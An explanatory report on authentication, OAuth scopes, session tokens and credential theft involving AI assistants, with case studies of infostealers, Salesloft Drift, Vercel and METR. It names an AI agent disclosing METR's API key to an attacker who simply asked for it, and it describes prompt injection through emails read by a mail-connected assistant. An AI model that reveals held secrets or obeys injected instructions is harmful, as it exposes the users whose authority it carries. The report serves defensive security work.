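# Identity and session security for AI agents that act on a user's behalf

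## What does an agent present to prove that it may act for someone?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions through tools. It can search a mailbox, change a document or query a database, then choose its next step based on the result. Many agents do this on behalf of a particular person, using access that the person has lent them. For every request, the service receiving it must establish who or what is making it (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization). Services also keep sessions, the periods after a login during which they treat a browser or program as signed in. Identity and session security is the decades-old field that covers all of this, and agents are a new kind of user for it.

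An agent looks much like any other program to a mail or file service. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, treats an agent as a client application to which the established rules apply. But people instruct agents differently. Clicking a button in a conventional program gives a clear order that an auditor can find later, while a user who forwards a long email thread to an agent and asks it to sort the matter out leaves it to work out how far its authority goes.

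Ana, an employee, has an assistant that reads her mail, edits her files in cloud storage and queries her company's internal wiki. When the assistant calls the mail service while Ana is asleep, the service receives only a string of characters as proof that it may act for her. What that string proves depends on how the assistant obtained it.

### Connecting a mailbox

The old way to give a program access to a user's account on another service was to hand over the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in clear text, and gets full access to the account with no time limit. The user cannot cut off one program without changing the password, which cuts off all of them. A break-in at any of the programs exposes the password and whatever it protects.

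OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server verifies Ana's identity, asks for her approval and issues the assistant its own credentials, which the mail service accepts. If Ana uses Gmail, Google runs both the authorization server and the mail service. The assistant's vendor has already registered with Google and holds a public client ID and a confidential client secret.

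1. Ana clicks a button to connect her mailbox. The assistant sends her browser to Google with its client ID, the scopes it wants (a scope is a named permission, such as reading mail), the address to which the browser should return, and a value by which it can match the reply to its own request.
2. Google establishes that the person at the browser is Ana. She logs in, or, if she has already done so that day, her browser's session cookie serves instead. The assistant takes no part in this and never handles her password.
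3. A consent screen lists the permissions, and Ana grants or refuses them. Google's guide for developers advises them to ask for each scope only when the need arises: a program that can save events to a calendar should wait until the user presses the button for it.
4. Google sends the browser back to the assistant's address with an authorization code. The code travels through the browser, where it might leak, so it is good for very little. Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most. The server must refuse a second use, and should then revoke any tokens it issued on the first.
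5. The assistant's server sends the code straight to Google together with the client secret. Google checks that it issued this code to this client and that the return address matches. It answers with an access token and, if the assistant needs lasting access, a refresh token. Thanks to the detour, the access token never passes through Ana's browser.
6. To read mail, the assistant attaches the access token to its request. Gmail checks the token and returns the messages. A token for the calendar would not open the contacts list.
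7. When the access token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token. The refresh token never goes to the mail service itself.

Ana's part ends with the third step. She leaves behind a grant, a standing permission under which Google keeps issuing tokens. How long it lasts without her depends on the provider. Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* lists a default lifetime of 90 days for a refresh token, or 24 hours for applications that run entirely inside a web page. Each use returns a new refresh token, so an assistant in regular use can keep working well past the first 90 days. Microsoft does not revoke the old token when it issues the new one, so the application has to delete it. Google allows 100 refresh tokens per account per application and cancels the oldest without warning when a new one would exceed the limit.

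By the end of the flow several secrets exist, in different hands.

| Secret | Where it sits | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's password and second factor | With Ana, who enters them only on Google's login page | Until she changes them |
| Session cookie | Ana's browser | Until she signs out or the session ends |
| Client secret | The vendor's server | Until the vendor replaces it |
| Authorization code | In transit through Ana's browser to the vendor's server | Minutes, for one use |
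| Access token | The vendor's server | Commonly about an hour |
| Refresh token | The vendor's server | Often months |

The vendor's server holds such tokens for every customer who has connected a mailbox, so it is a more valuable target than any one laptop. If Ana instead installs an assistant on her own computer, the tokens are stored there. The client secret is there too, inside a program that anyone can download and take apart. Google says that in this case the secret "is obviously not treated as a secret". Newer versions of the flow compensate for this with a check called PKCE, in which the program creates a new secret for each connection and must present it when it redeems the code.

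### Five ways to hold authority

An OAuth token belongs to a named application, covers a list of scopes, and expires. Ana can withdraw one application's grant without affecting the others. Most OAuth tokens are also bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use without proving that they hold a cryptographic key (Jones and Hardt, 2012).

A signed-in browser session gives an agent much more access. Some assistants click and type in a browser where Ana has already logged in to a site, and the browser attaches her session cookie to every request it sends there. No consent screen appears and no scopes apply, so the agent can do whatever Ana can on that site. South notes that such agents bypass the controls that services have built into their APIs, the interfaces meant for programs, and that it is nearly impossible to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

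An API key is a fixed string that a service issues to a developer or organization, whose program sends it with each call. It often has no expiry date or link to a particular person. If the company's wiki accepted one key from every employee's assistant, it could not tell Ana's query from a colleague's. According to earlier work cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity in its own right.

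A service account belongs to an application rather than a person. The application signs a request with a private key and exchanges it for an access token, and Google doesn't ask any user for consent. This suits a program that indexes the wiki every night, but is a worse fit for Ana's assistant because the wiki applies the account's permissions rather than hers. If the account can read the personnel pages, the assistant can read them for Ana, even if she isn't allowed to see them herself.

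An agent could also present Ana's own password. All of Hardt's objections apply to an agent that holds it, and a login that requires a second factor will stop the agent unless Ana is there to respond. The 2012 version of OAuth did let a highly trusted program exchange a password for a token in a single request, so the program didn't need to store the password. Hardt reserved this for cases where no other method was available.

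The assistant reaches the wiki through a connector, which is a link between an agent and an outside service. Many connectors now use MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Ana's company runs a program called an MCP server in front of the wiki, and the assistant includes an MCP client that connects to it. The server can offer prompts, read-only material such as files, and tools, which are functions the model chooses to call. When Ana asks about the travel policy, the model picks the search tool, the client passes the call to the server, and the server queries the wiki and returns text for the model to read.

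MCP carries requests and does not replace any of the five credentials. Its original design had no authentication, and its community later settled on OAuth for the link between client and server. The MCP server still has to authenticate to the wiki. South, writing in October 2025, found no full standard for that second link and a good deal of custom work. So Ana may approve a carefully set up OAuth connection to an MCP server that then accesses the wiki with one API key shared by all users.

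### What a second factor protects

Multi-factor login requires Ana to provide something besides her password, such as a code from her phone. It protects the login itself. Afterward, her browser holds a session cookie, which the service accepts instead of another login until the session ends. The service may also accept the cookie at the second step of the OAuth flow, so whoever holds it could approve a new application in Ana's name unless the service requires a fresh login. Access and refresh tokens can also be used without repeating the second factor, although Ana's second factor was part of the process that produced them.

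Asking for the phone at every request would defeat the purpose of an assistant that works while Ana is away, so services shorten the life of the credential instead. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* limits access tokens for applications on its systems to one hour. The ministry explains that with an eight-hour token, it could not end a compromised user's session until the eight hours were up. It tells developers to use refresh tokens, which let an application continue past the hour, but each refresh takes the application back to the authorization server, where the ministry can refuse to renew access.

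Organizations can also force people to log in again. Google lets administrators of its cloud platform set sessions of between one and 24 hours. The limit also applies to outside applications that hold the platform's scope, whose calls fail after the session expires until the user logs in again. Google therefore tells developers not to run long jobs on a server with a user's credentials. An assistant that works overnight is one such job, and shortening its session makes it more secure but less convenient.

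### Whose name goes into the log

If something happens to Ana's mailbox at night, an investigator will first want to know whether Ana did it. Whether the investigator can tell depends on whether her assistant was impersonating her or acting under delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes the two. An assistant that impersonates Ana has her rights within some defined context, and no recipient of the token can tell it from her. Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it is representing her. A delegation token typically names both, with Ana as the subject and the assistant as the actor.

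Suppose the assistant deletes a message through Ana's signed-in browser. This is impersonation, and the log record identifies only Ana. Microsoft's reference for its Exchange mail logs includes a sample record of a deletion made in a web browser, which contains the user's address, an IP address, a session number and a description of the browser. Of these fields, only the IP address might show whether a person or software deleted the message, and only if the browser runs on the vendor's machines.

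The log can show more when the agent uses an OAuth token. Google's *Gmail log events* describes fields for the name of the application that performed the action, its OAuth client ID, and whether it was impersonating a user. Microsoft's sample record of mailbox access includes both an application ID and the user's address. An investigator who finds both can at least see that the request came through the assistant. When an application acts under its own identity, as with a service account, Microsoft records the user type as "Application" rather than the "Regular" used for a person, and Ana's name might not appear as the one who acted. According to Microsoft's *Get access on behalf of a user*, the access token itself indicates whether the application acts for a signed-in user or for itself.

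South's complaint that services often log an agent's call as if the user had made it therefore fits browser agents better than these two mail services. But the application's name and client ID don't show whether Ana pressed a button in the assistant or the model decided on the step alone. Google's *OAuth log events* now lists one field for whether an AI agent performed the action and another for whether a user approved it, though Google so far names the agent's product only for flows in Workspace Studio, its automation service. Since an update announced in Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025), Gmail also records when Google's assistant Gemini reads messages for a user, and lists Gemini as the application.

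Delegation is recorded more clearly for human helpers than for agents. If Ana makes a colleague a delegate of her mailbox, the log has a field for the colleague's address, as Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery* shows. McGuinness (2026) finds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, that existing specifications supply the components for representing an agent acting for someone, but no consistent way to do it.

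### The confused deputy

A log that names both parties cannot show whose wishes the assistant was carrying out. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send its debugging output there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing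 information was lost.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having both the customer's authority and its own, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority in this way. Checking file names would not have fixed the problem, because customers sometimes had good reason to write to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the customer would then have had to pass it a capability for that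 file, which the customer did not have.

Hardy also observes that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. Similarly, a model that summarizes whatever text it receives can do little harm until Ana connects it to her mailbox. From then on, it reads messages from strangers while holding her authority to search, edit and perhaps send mail. One of those messages may contain text that the assistant treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The assistant is more exposed than the compiler in one respect, because it receives Ana's request and the stranger's email as a single text, while the compiler received file names and source code as separate inputs.

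### How Ana's assistant can go wrong

If the assistant's credential is a bearer token or session cookie, a thief who copies it can use it on another machine without Ana's second factor.

An outsider can mislead the assistant, as the user at Tymshare misled the compiler. The token, the application's name and the log entry are all still genuine. Stronger authentication would not prevent this, because the right program is making the request.

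Another party can also pose as the assistant. Hardt warns that a client ID is public and must never be used alone as proof of identity, so the vendor's server must also present its client secret. The secret does not protect against an impostor that registers its own application under a similar name. If Ana mistakes that name for the assistant's on the consent screen and approves the request, Google issues valid tokens to the impostor.

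## How much access do such agents usually hold?

The harm that a thief, an impostor or a misleading email can cause through Ana's assistant depends on the permissions she and her employer have approved. The best-known assistants have broad permissions. OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) both offer connectors that can search nearly everything the user can open in a mail account and file store, and both companies now also ask for permission to send mail and change files.

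### Narrow and broad permissions

Google and Microsoft define the permissions that a vendor can ask for. Google divides access to Gmail into 14 scopes, six of which matter most for an assistant. It offers a similar choice for Drive, its file storage service.

| Scope | What it allows | Google's classification |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the text of messages | Restricted |
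| gmail.readonly | Read all messages and settings | Restricted |
| gmail.send | Send mail | Sensitive |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, write and send mail, but not delete it permanently | Restricted |
| Full mailbox scope | All of this, plus permanent deletion | Restricted |
| drive.file | See, edit, create and delete only files the user has used with the application | Non-sensitive |
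| drive.readonly | See and download every file | Restricted |
| drive | See, edit, create and delete every file | Restricted |

The classification determines how closely Google vets an application. A vendor that stores data from restricted scopes on its servers must also go through a security assessment. Google puts sending mail in a lower class than reading it.

Some permissions that would suit an assistant do not exist. No scope covers drafts alone, so an assistant that only prepares replies for Ana to check must also be allowed to send them. She also cannot limit it to mail from one sender or from the past month. Google has scopes that let an add-on see a message only while the user is working with the add-on. Those would suit a button that summarizes the open email, but not an assistant that works overnight.

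A much narrower scope is available for files. In *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, Google tells developers not to request a broad scope if their features only upload, download or delete specific files or create folders. An assistant that searches the whole Drive does more than that, so the rule doesn't stop its vendor from requesting a broader scope.

The same Microsoft permission name can refer to either a delegated permission or an application permission. A delegated permission to read mail lets an application read whatever the signed-in user can read. An application permission works with nobody signed in and normally covers every mailbox in the organization. The delegated form of Files.Read.All covers all the files Ana can open, not all her company's files. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026), an independent review, makes this point about a permission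 list that looks "terribly extensive" at first glance. Claude's Microsoft connector uses only delegated permissions.

Vendors do offer company-wide access by other routes. Anthropic has instructions for connecting Claude to Google data through a service account with domain-wide delegation, which lets one account act for any employee within the scopes an administrator lists. If the administrator leaves the scopes field empty, the connector requests Google's broad cloud platform scope.

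### What ChatGPT and Claude request

ChatGPT requests the gmail.modify scope for Gmail, according to OpenAI's Chinese-language help page *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式* ("Using Google apps in ChatGPT"). For Drive, it requests drive.readonly and, for actions that create, change, share or delete files, the full drive scope. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* says ChatGPT requests the scopes needed for the actions a company has enabled, so a company that switches off editing should see a shorter list.

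The list can also grow. OpenAI scheduled new actions for Drive, Google Meet and the BigQuery database for June 15, 2026. If a company had set ChatGPT to enable new actions by default and had already marked it as a trusted application at Google, its employees could get them without anyone deciding to add them.

Anthropic describes what Claude can do in a Google account but does not list the scopes. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says Claude can read, draft, send and forward mail, and can share, move and trash files in Drive. By default, Claude asks the user before doing any of these except reading and drafting. Anthropic's product documentation page *Gmail* describes the same connector as read-only, but it is probably out of date, since 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reports sending as a new ability.

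Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector security guide* lists 33 permissions, 25 for reading and eight for writing. The read permissions include access to chats, channel messages, and meeting transcripts and recordings. The write permissions let Claude send mail, edit and delete files, post in Teams (Microsoft's chat service), and create inbox rules, which sort or forward mail automatically.

OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists 14 permissions for mail. Some let ChatGPT read shared mailboxes and send mail from them. Another, offline_access, keeps the connection working without a new login each time. OpenAI's review screen for administrators marks some actions as "Upcoming", so a company can approve a permission before the function that needs it is available.

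Both vendors then add their own limits. Approving a Microsoft permission does not switch on the corresponding action in ChatGPT, and Anthropic keeps Claude from posting in Teams until an administrator enables it. But these limits apply only inside the vendors' products. Microsoft checks only the token, so anyone holding a token that permits sending mail can send it, whatever the settings in ChatGPT or Claude. The permission list is therefore a better guide than those settings to the damage a stolen token could do.

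### Why the permissions run broad

Part of the reason is technical. Microsoft has a narrow permission, Sites.Selected, that limits an application to chosen sites in SharePoint, its service for company documents. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI supports it for live search. Anthropic says this is because the underlying search covers the whole tenant (the company's entire Microsoft environment) and so requires permission to read every site the user can read. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* describes a list of allowed sites that administrators can use instead. OpenAI enforces that list itself, but the underlying Microsoft permission still covers all the sites.

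A vendor also has to ask for permission before anyone knows what the assistant will do with it. Ana consents once, when she connects her mailbox, and every later task uses that consent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a research survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), observes that an agent's plan is often incomplete at this point. The agent may discover that it needs one document only after reading another. Two routes to the same result can also need different permissions. An assistant preparing a report could process the records itself or pass them to an outside service, and only the second choice discloses them to someone else. A list of scopes fixed in advance has to cover every route or rule some out. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds that a token's contents stay the same after the server issues it, even if circumstances change.

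Consent screens seldom let anyone grant only part of the access requested. Microsoft's approval screen for administrators has no checkboxes for individual permissions, so they must accept the whole request or cancel it. With Claude's remote Microsoft connector, which Anthropic hosts, one administrator's acceptance approves all the requested permissions, including write permissions, for every user in the company, unless the company later revokes some. Individuals can also grant broad access, as an employee of the web hosting company Vercel did by choosing "Allow All" for an outside AI product.

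Requesting fewer permissions later may not reduce an agent's access either. Anthropic warns that Entra, Microsoft's identity service, puts every permission a company has previously approved for an application into each new token, regardless of what the application requests. If Ana's company approved sending in January and the assistant asks only to read in June, its new token still allows sending. To remove that access, the company has to withdraw the old approval.

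Delegated access limits Ana's assistant to what she can reach herself, but that may include a project she left years ago and folders that colleagues shared with the whole company. Her assistant's searches will cover these places even though she never looks there. The problem is greater for people with administrative roles. The security blog ad-cloud-sec argues from Microsoft's documentation that the rights attached to such a role count as the user's own, most clearly in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. If so, an administrator's assistant could read files that an ordinary employee's assistant could not, even though both assistants have the same permission list.

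The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* covers this kind of inheritance in entry ASI03, on identity and privilege abuse. OWASP (2025), a community that publishes security guidance, compiled the list with more than 100 contributors. According to *OWASP ASI03*, a summary by the security company PointGuard AI, the entry describes agents that lack an identity of their own, so they cannot be limited to the access they need. The patterns include an agent that hands all its access to a helper with a narrow job, and one that stores credentials which a later session then misuses. The list reflects expert judgment about which risks are critical, not measurements of how often they occur, and the contributors OWASP names include cybersecurity companies.

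Finally, access tends to last longer than the need for it. Microsoft's 90-day limit on refresh tokens restarts with each use, so even an assistant that Ana uses once a month never reaches it. ChatGPT can run tasks that start whenever a new message arrives in Gmail, and these continue until someone pauses or deletes them or disconnects the account. Disconnecting the account ends the access but does not delete chats or saved memories that contain what ChatGPT has already read.

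### Agents in the user's browser

Ana may instead let an agent work in her own browser, where it uses her session cookies and none of these permission lists applies. The browser holds cookies for every site she is signed in to, so an agent asked to compare train fares can also open her mail, her bank and the payroll site, and each site will treat it as Ana.

Many companies use single sign-on, which lets an employee open all of their work applications with one login. An agent working in Ana's signed-in browser can therefore enter applications that she has not opened that day or has never used. Its access depends on which sessions are active at the moment, and nobody has recorded or approved that access.

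The agent can also do more within each site. Gmail's modify scope does not let an assistant change Ana's mail filters, because Google has a separate scope for settings, but an agent in her browser can change them on the settings page. The service can hardly tell the agent from Ana, so it cannot easily apply stricter rules to the agent.

A bank may still ask for a code from Ana's phone before it makes a payment, and the agent's vendor may block certain sites or ask her before the agent acts on them. A simpler way to limit the agent's access is to run it in a separate browser profile, which starts with no cookies. The agent can then reach only the accounts that Ana signs in to there, but she has to log in again for each account it needs, which is much of the work she hoped to avoid.

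### How much of the access is excess?

A permission list shows what an assistant may do, but not how much of that access it needs. Measuring the excess would require comparing the permissions with the calls the assistant makes over several weeks. Companies have the data to do this. For example, according to Anthropic, the customer's audit log records every call that Claude's Microsoft connector makes, including the user, the operation and the resource.

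Most industry figures don't measure how much access each agent holds. Netskope's *AI Agents and the OAuth Trust Problem at Scale* (2026) estimates that each agent holds around ten OAuth grants, and concludes that a company with 1,000 employees and five agents per employee has 50,000 active tokens to manage. Netskope doesn't explain the estimate of ten, and the five is an assumption, so the 50,000 is only an illustration. Netskope also sells a product for controlling this access, but its observation that developers request broad scopes "just in case" fits what OpenAI and Anthropic document.

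Other sellers of identity products have reported 82 or 144 machine identities for every human one. Machine identities include the service accounts, keys and certificates that ordinary software has used for decades, so these ratios are weak evidence about agents, and they don't measure what each identity can do. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures on agents that share API keys, but those figures concern how agents identify themselves, and an agent with its own identity can still have far too much access.

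Comparing two versions of one product is more informative. Anthropic's security guide lists 33 permissions for the connector. Anthropic's *Microsoft 365*, a guide for companies that register the connector as their own application, pre-selects eight, all for reading. Some of the 33 are weaker forms of others on the list, so the real gap is smaller. For example, permission to read basic details of messages adds nothing to permission to read the messages. The important differences are that the longer list includes eight write permissions and access to channel messages and meeting records.

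Some features don't work without these permissions. In the version of the connector that runs on the user's computer, searching Teams messages and requesting a meeting transcript each produce an error until an administrator approves a further permission. Searching mail and files works with the standard set. A company that wants an assistant mainly to find things and answer questions can therefore grant far fewer permissions than the full list.

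### The case for broad access

Vendors have a reasonable argument for requesting broad access. Ana cannot predict everything she will want the assistant to do. If she had to select each file before the assistant could read it, she would be doing much of the work herself. Frequent permission requests would also interrupt her, and people who see the same request many times a day tend to approve it without reading it.

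For reading, the argument largely holds. Under drive.file, an assistant could not find a contract whose name and location Ana has forgotten, because she has never opened it with the assistant. Search has to cover material that nobody has selected, but it does not have to cover everything. With OpenAI's list of allowed SharePoint sites, a company can exclude some sites, such as the one for personnel files, on the assumption that search remains useful without them.

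The argument for a broad grant is weaker for write access. Finding a document does not require permission to delete it, and a broad grant spares Ana only one extra consent screen, which she would otherwise see the first time she asked the assistant to send something. Even with a broad grant, Claude by default needs her approval before it sends mail from Gmail, and she cannot turn off that requirement in its Microsoft connector. Google already advises developers to request each scope when the user first needs it. Companies can do something similar with ChatGPT by enabling its write actions only when employees need them.

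The assistant's usefulness also doesn't justify keeping its access after Ana has stopped using it. A forgotten permission saves her no time, but anyone who gets the token can still use it.

An agent's good behavior so far is not enough to justify giving it broad access. Zhou and Zhang propose evaluating agents on the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as on what the agents did. By that standard, an assistant that has never sent an unwanted email is still a risk if it can email anybody.

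The argument for letting an assistant inherit its user's rights is stronger. Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent might perform, so they would rather reuse a company's existing rules. An employee's assistant would then inherit the employee's access to documents without anyone rewriting the policy. A separate set of rules for agents would also have to be kept up to date, and could contain mistakes. But in their design the inherited rights are only an upper limit, and each delegation sets narrower bounds within it, such as permission to edit proposals but not budgets. The delegated permissions that ChatGPT and Claude request from Microsoft provide the upper limit, but leave most of the narrower bounds to the vendors' own settings.

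## How are an agent's sessions and tokens stolen?

Attackers have taken credentials like those of Ana's assistant mainly from the user's own computer, where the browser keeps its session cookies, and from the servers of companies that hold tokens and keys for many customers. In some cases a developer had published a secret by mistake, so attackers didn't have to break in.

### Malware on the user's computer

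Ana's browser saves cookies on her disk so that she stays signed in after a restart. Malware called an infostealer copies these cookies, along with saved passwords and other credentials, and sends them to the attacker. Google introduced encryption for sensitive browser data in 2024, but Okta, a company that sells login services, says that infostealer developers quickly found ways around it.

In late August 2026, Anthropic began locking some users out of their Claude accounts because infostealers had copied their sessions. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the email Anthropic sent them. Anthropic had identified five malware families on Windows and one on a small number of Macs. It wrote that such malware usually reaches a computer through unofficial downloads or malicious apps and takes whatever credentials it finds, rather than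 targeting one service, and that a user's Claude session "was likely one of the many things it collected". Anthropic had no reason to believe that the malware had come through Claude. One affected user traced the infection to a pirated game.

*Anthropic Warning* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the attackers used the stolen sessions to enter paid accounts and consume the victims' usage allowances. Some also ran up charges. Anthropic signed the affected users out, which made the copied cookies useless. It also removed their saved payment methods and refunded the unauthorized charges.

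Signing a user out does not remove the malware, which can copy the new session after the next login, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* points out. Anthropic therefore told users to remove the malware before setting a new password and turning on a second factor for the email account they use with Claude, and before changing any passwords saved in their browsers.

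### Could the thieves read connected mail?

Stolen paid usage is a limited loss that Anthropic could refund, but a stolen session that reaches mail and files can do more harm. *Stolen Claude session cookies can reach corporate Gmail* (September 2, 2026), a VentureBeat analysis reposted by the Dominican news site Despertar Matinal, reports that some of the hijacked accounts had standing access to corporate Gmail and Drive.

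Someone who steals a user's Claude session can use the accounts connected to it without stealing their tokens. If Ana has connected her work mailbox to Claude, Anthropic keeps the Google token on its servers. When the thief asks Claude to search her mail, Anthropic attaches the token to the request as it does for her. Google receives a valid token from the application it expects and does not ask for Ana's second factor. Any request for approval before Claude sends mail would appear on the thief's screen.

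There is no public evidence that anyone did this during the August campaign. Zorz and Abdullahi describe misuse of paid accounts, and Zorz mentions no victim whose mail or files the attackers opened. The attackers may have had no interest in mail, since they can resell paid usage without reading anything. But such a search would also be hard to spot, because Google's log would show Claude reading Ana's mail, just as it does when she asks a question herself. So the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no one tried.

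### How many AI logins turn up in stolen data?

Infostealers collect so much data that sellers give some of it away to attract subscribers. Okta examined one such batch, which appeared on Telegram on August 2, 2026 and contained data from 5,871 infected machines. Okta searched it for session tokens and API keys, and checked which tokens had not yet expired when the batch came out. The counts for some of the services were as follows.

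| Service | Session tokens | Unexpired on August 2 | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft, all services | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon, all services | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Notion, a shared workspace | 90 | 79 | 86 |
| Cursor, a coding assistant | 32 | 16 | 26 |

The largest numbers, those for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, may include tokens from people who never used the companies' AI products, because each company uses one login for all its services. Anthropic's tokens are a better guide to stolen AI accounts. They came from 404 machines, about 7% of the total, and 29% of the tokens were unexpired.

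OpenAI is missing from the table because it uses a different token format. Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI, and 555 unencrypted tokens that probably belonged to AI services. Across the two formats, 1,843 tokens had not expired. Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens. That conclusion may depend on the general Google logins, because Okta doesn't report how many machines the OpenAI tokens came from.

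An unexpired token may not work, because the service can end a session early, as Anthropic did for its users in August. Okta does not report trying any of the tokens, so the 164 unexpired Anthropic tokens are an upper limit on how many of them a thief could have used. The evidence for the API keys is firmer, because Okta's search confirmed that 24 of them were still valid. Those keys belonged to accounts at OpenAI, Google's Gemini, and two services through which developers run models, Groq and OpenRouter.

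The nearly 6,000 machines yielded only 24 API keys, but most people never create one. Those who do often store it in a plain text file so that an agent on their computer can use it, and Okta has seen newer infostealers that look for such files. Every machine in the batch was already infected, so the study cannot show how likely a user is to lose a session. It also covers only one free batch, and Okta sells a product that detects hijacked sessions.

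The greater danger to Ana's mail is the theft of her general logins, because someone with her Google session can open Gmail without going through an agent. Infostealers threatened mailboxes long before assistants existed, and an assistant's own session adds a second way in.

### The theft of METR's API key

Attackers stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, through a researcher's personal cloud server. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) describes the incident, based on METR's own disclosure. The researcher was running agents on the server, with a dashboard that was supposed to require a Google login. AI had written much of the dashboard's code, and a flaw silently turned off the login, so anyone on the internet could use the dashboard for several days.

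In March 2026, an attacker obtained an API key belonging to METR by asking an AI agent for it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model provider had given METR for free. The key gave access only to METR's account for publicly available models, and METR believes that the attacker obtained no sensitive information.

METR did not notice immediately because its evaluations normally use a lot of compute and it had set no spending cap. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and tightened its rules on putting METR credentials on equipment it does not own. The researcher's agents needed to use the key but did not need the ability to reveal it to whoever was typing.

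Okta mentions two other recent bills for stolen AI usage, one of nearly $1 million for an organization and one of $25,000 for a software architect.

### Salesloft Drift

A thief who infects Ana's laptop gets her credentials, but one who breaks into a vendor's servers may get those of every customer who has connected an account. This happened in August 2025 to Drift, a marketing tool made by Salesloft. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and some had also connected it to Gmail.

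*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker used Drift's OAuth tokens to export large amounts of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 until at least August 18. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google, think finding these credentials was the main purpose of the attack. Companies' support records often contain such secrets because customers and staff paste them in when trying to solve a problem.

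On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Salesforce were safe. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens. The August 20 revocation had not affected them because Salesforce cannot revoke a token that Google issued.

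The attacker could read only the mailboxes that users had connected to Drift, not others at the same companies, because the tokens' access was narrow. A service account that can act for any employee would not have limited the damage this way.

The widely repeated figure of more than 700 affected organizations appears in saastoolscout (2026), a blog that relies on other outlets' reporting. Larsen and colleagues give no total. The blog also suggests that the attacker had probably obtained the tokens through earlier phishing. But according to Workday, a business software company that used Drift, Salesloft confirmed on August 26 that an attacker had compromised Salesloft's own systems.

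Workday learned of the problem on August 23, more than two weeks after the exports began and three days after Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens. Workday disconnected Drift and started checking which of its suppliers used the tool.

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried to enter the company's systems with tokens from the theft and that its defenses stopped them.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

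The best-documented theft of an AI agent's tokens began at Context.ai, an AI company, and exposed the secrets of companies that had never dealt with it. In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite with agents that produced documents, spreadsheets and presentations and, with a user's permission, could act in the user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, signed up with a work account.

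The attack went through six stages.

1. In about February 2026, an infostealer probably infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Hudson Rock, a firm that collects infostealer data, found a record of the infection.
2. In March, an intruder entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Context.ai ran the office suite. Context.ai says it detected and stopped the intrusion that month.
3. The intruder had by then probably copied the OAuth tokens of some of the suite's users. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the theft took place before the company shut down the environment.
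4. The attacker used one of the tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. The employee had granted the suite broad access by choosing "Allow All". Vercel (2026) says that the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account.
5. The attacker moved from there to the employee's Vercel account and into one of Vercel's internal environments.
6. Inside, the attacker read customers' environment variables. These are settings that a hosting company passes to a customer's program when it runs, and they often include database passwords and API keys.

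The first stage is less certain than some reports suggest. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement as one of its sources, but the statement doesn't mention malware. According to The Stack, Hudson Rock inferred the infection's connection to the breach because it had no other record of a compromise at Context.ai in the period beforehand. *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, by the security company Wiz, describes the infection only as a possible cause.

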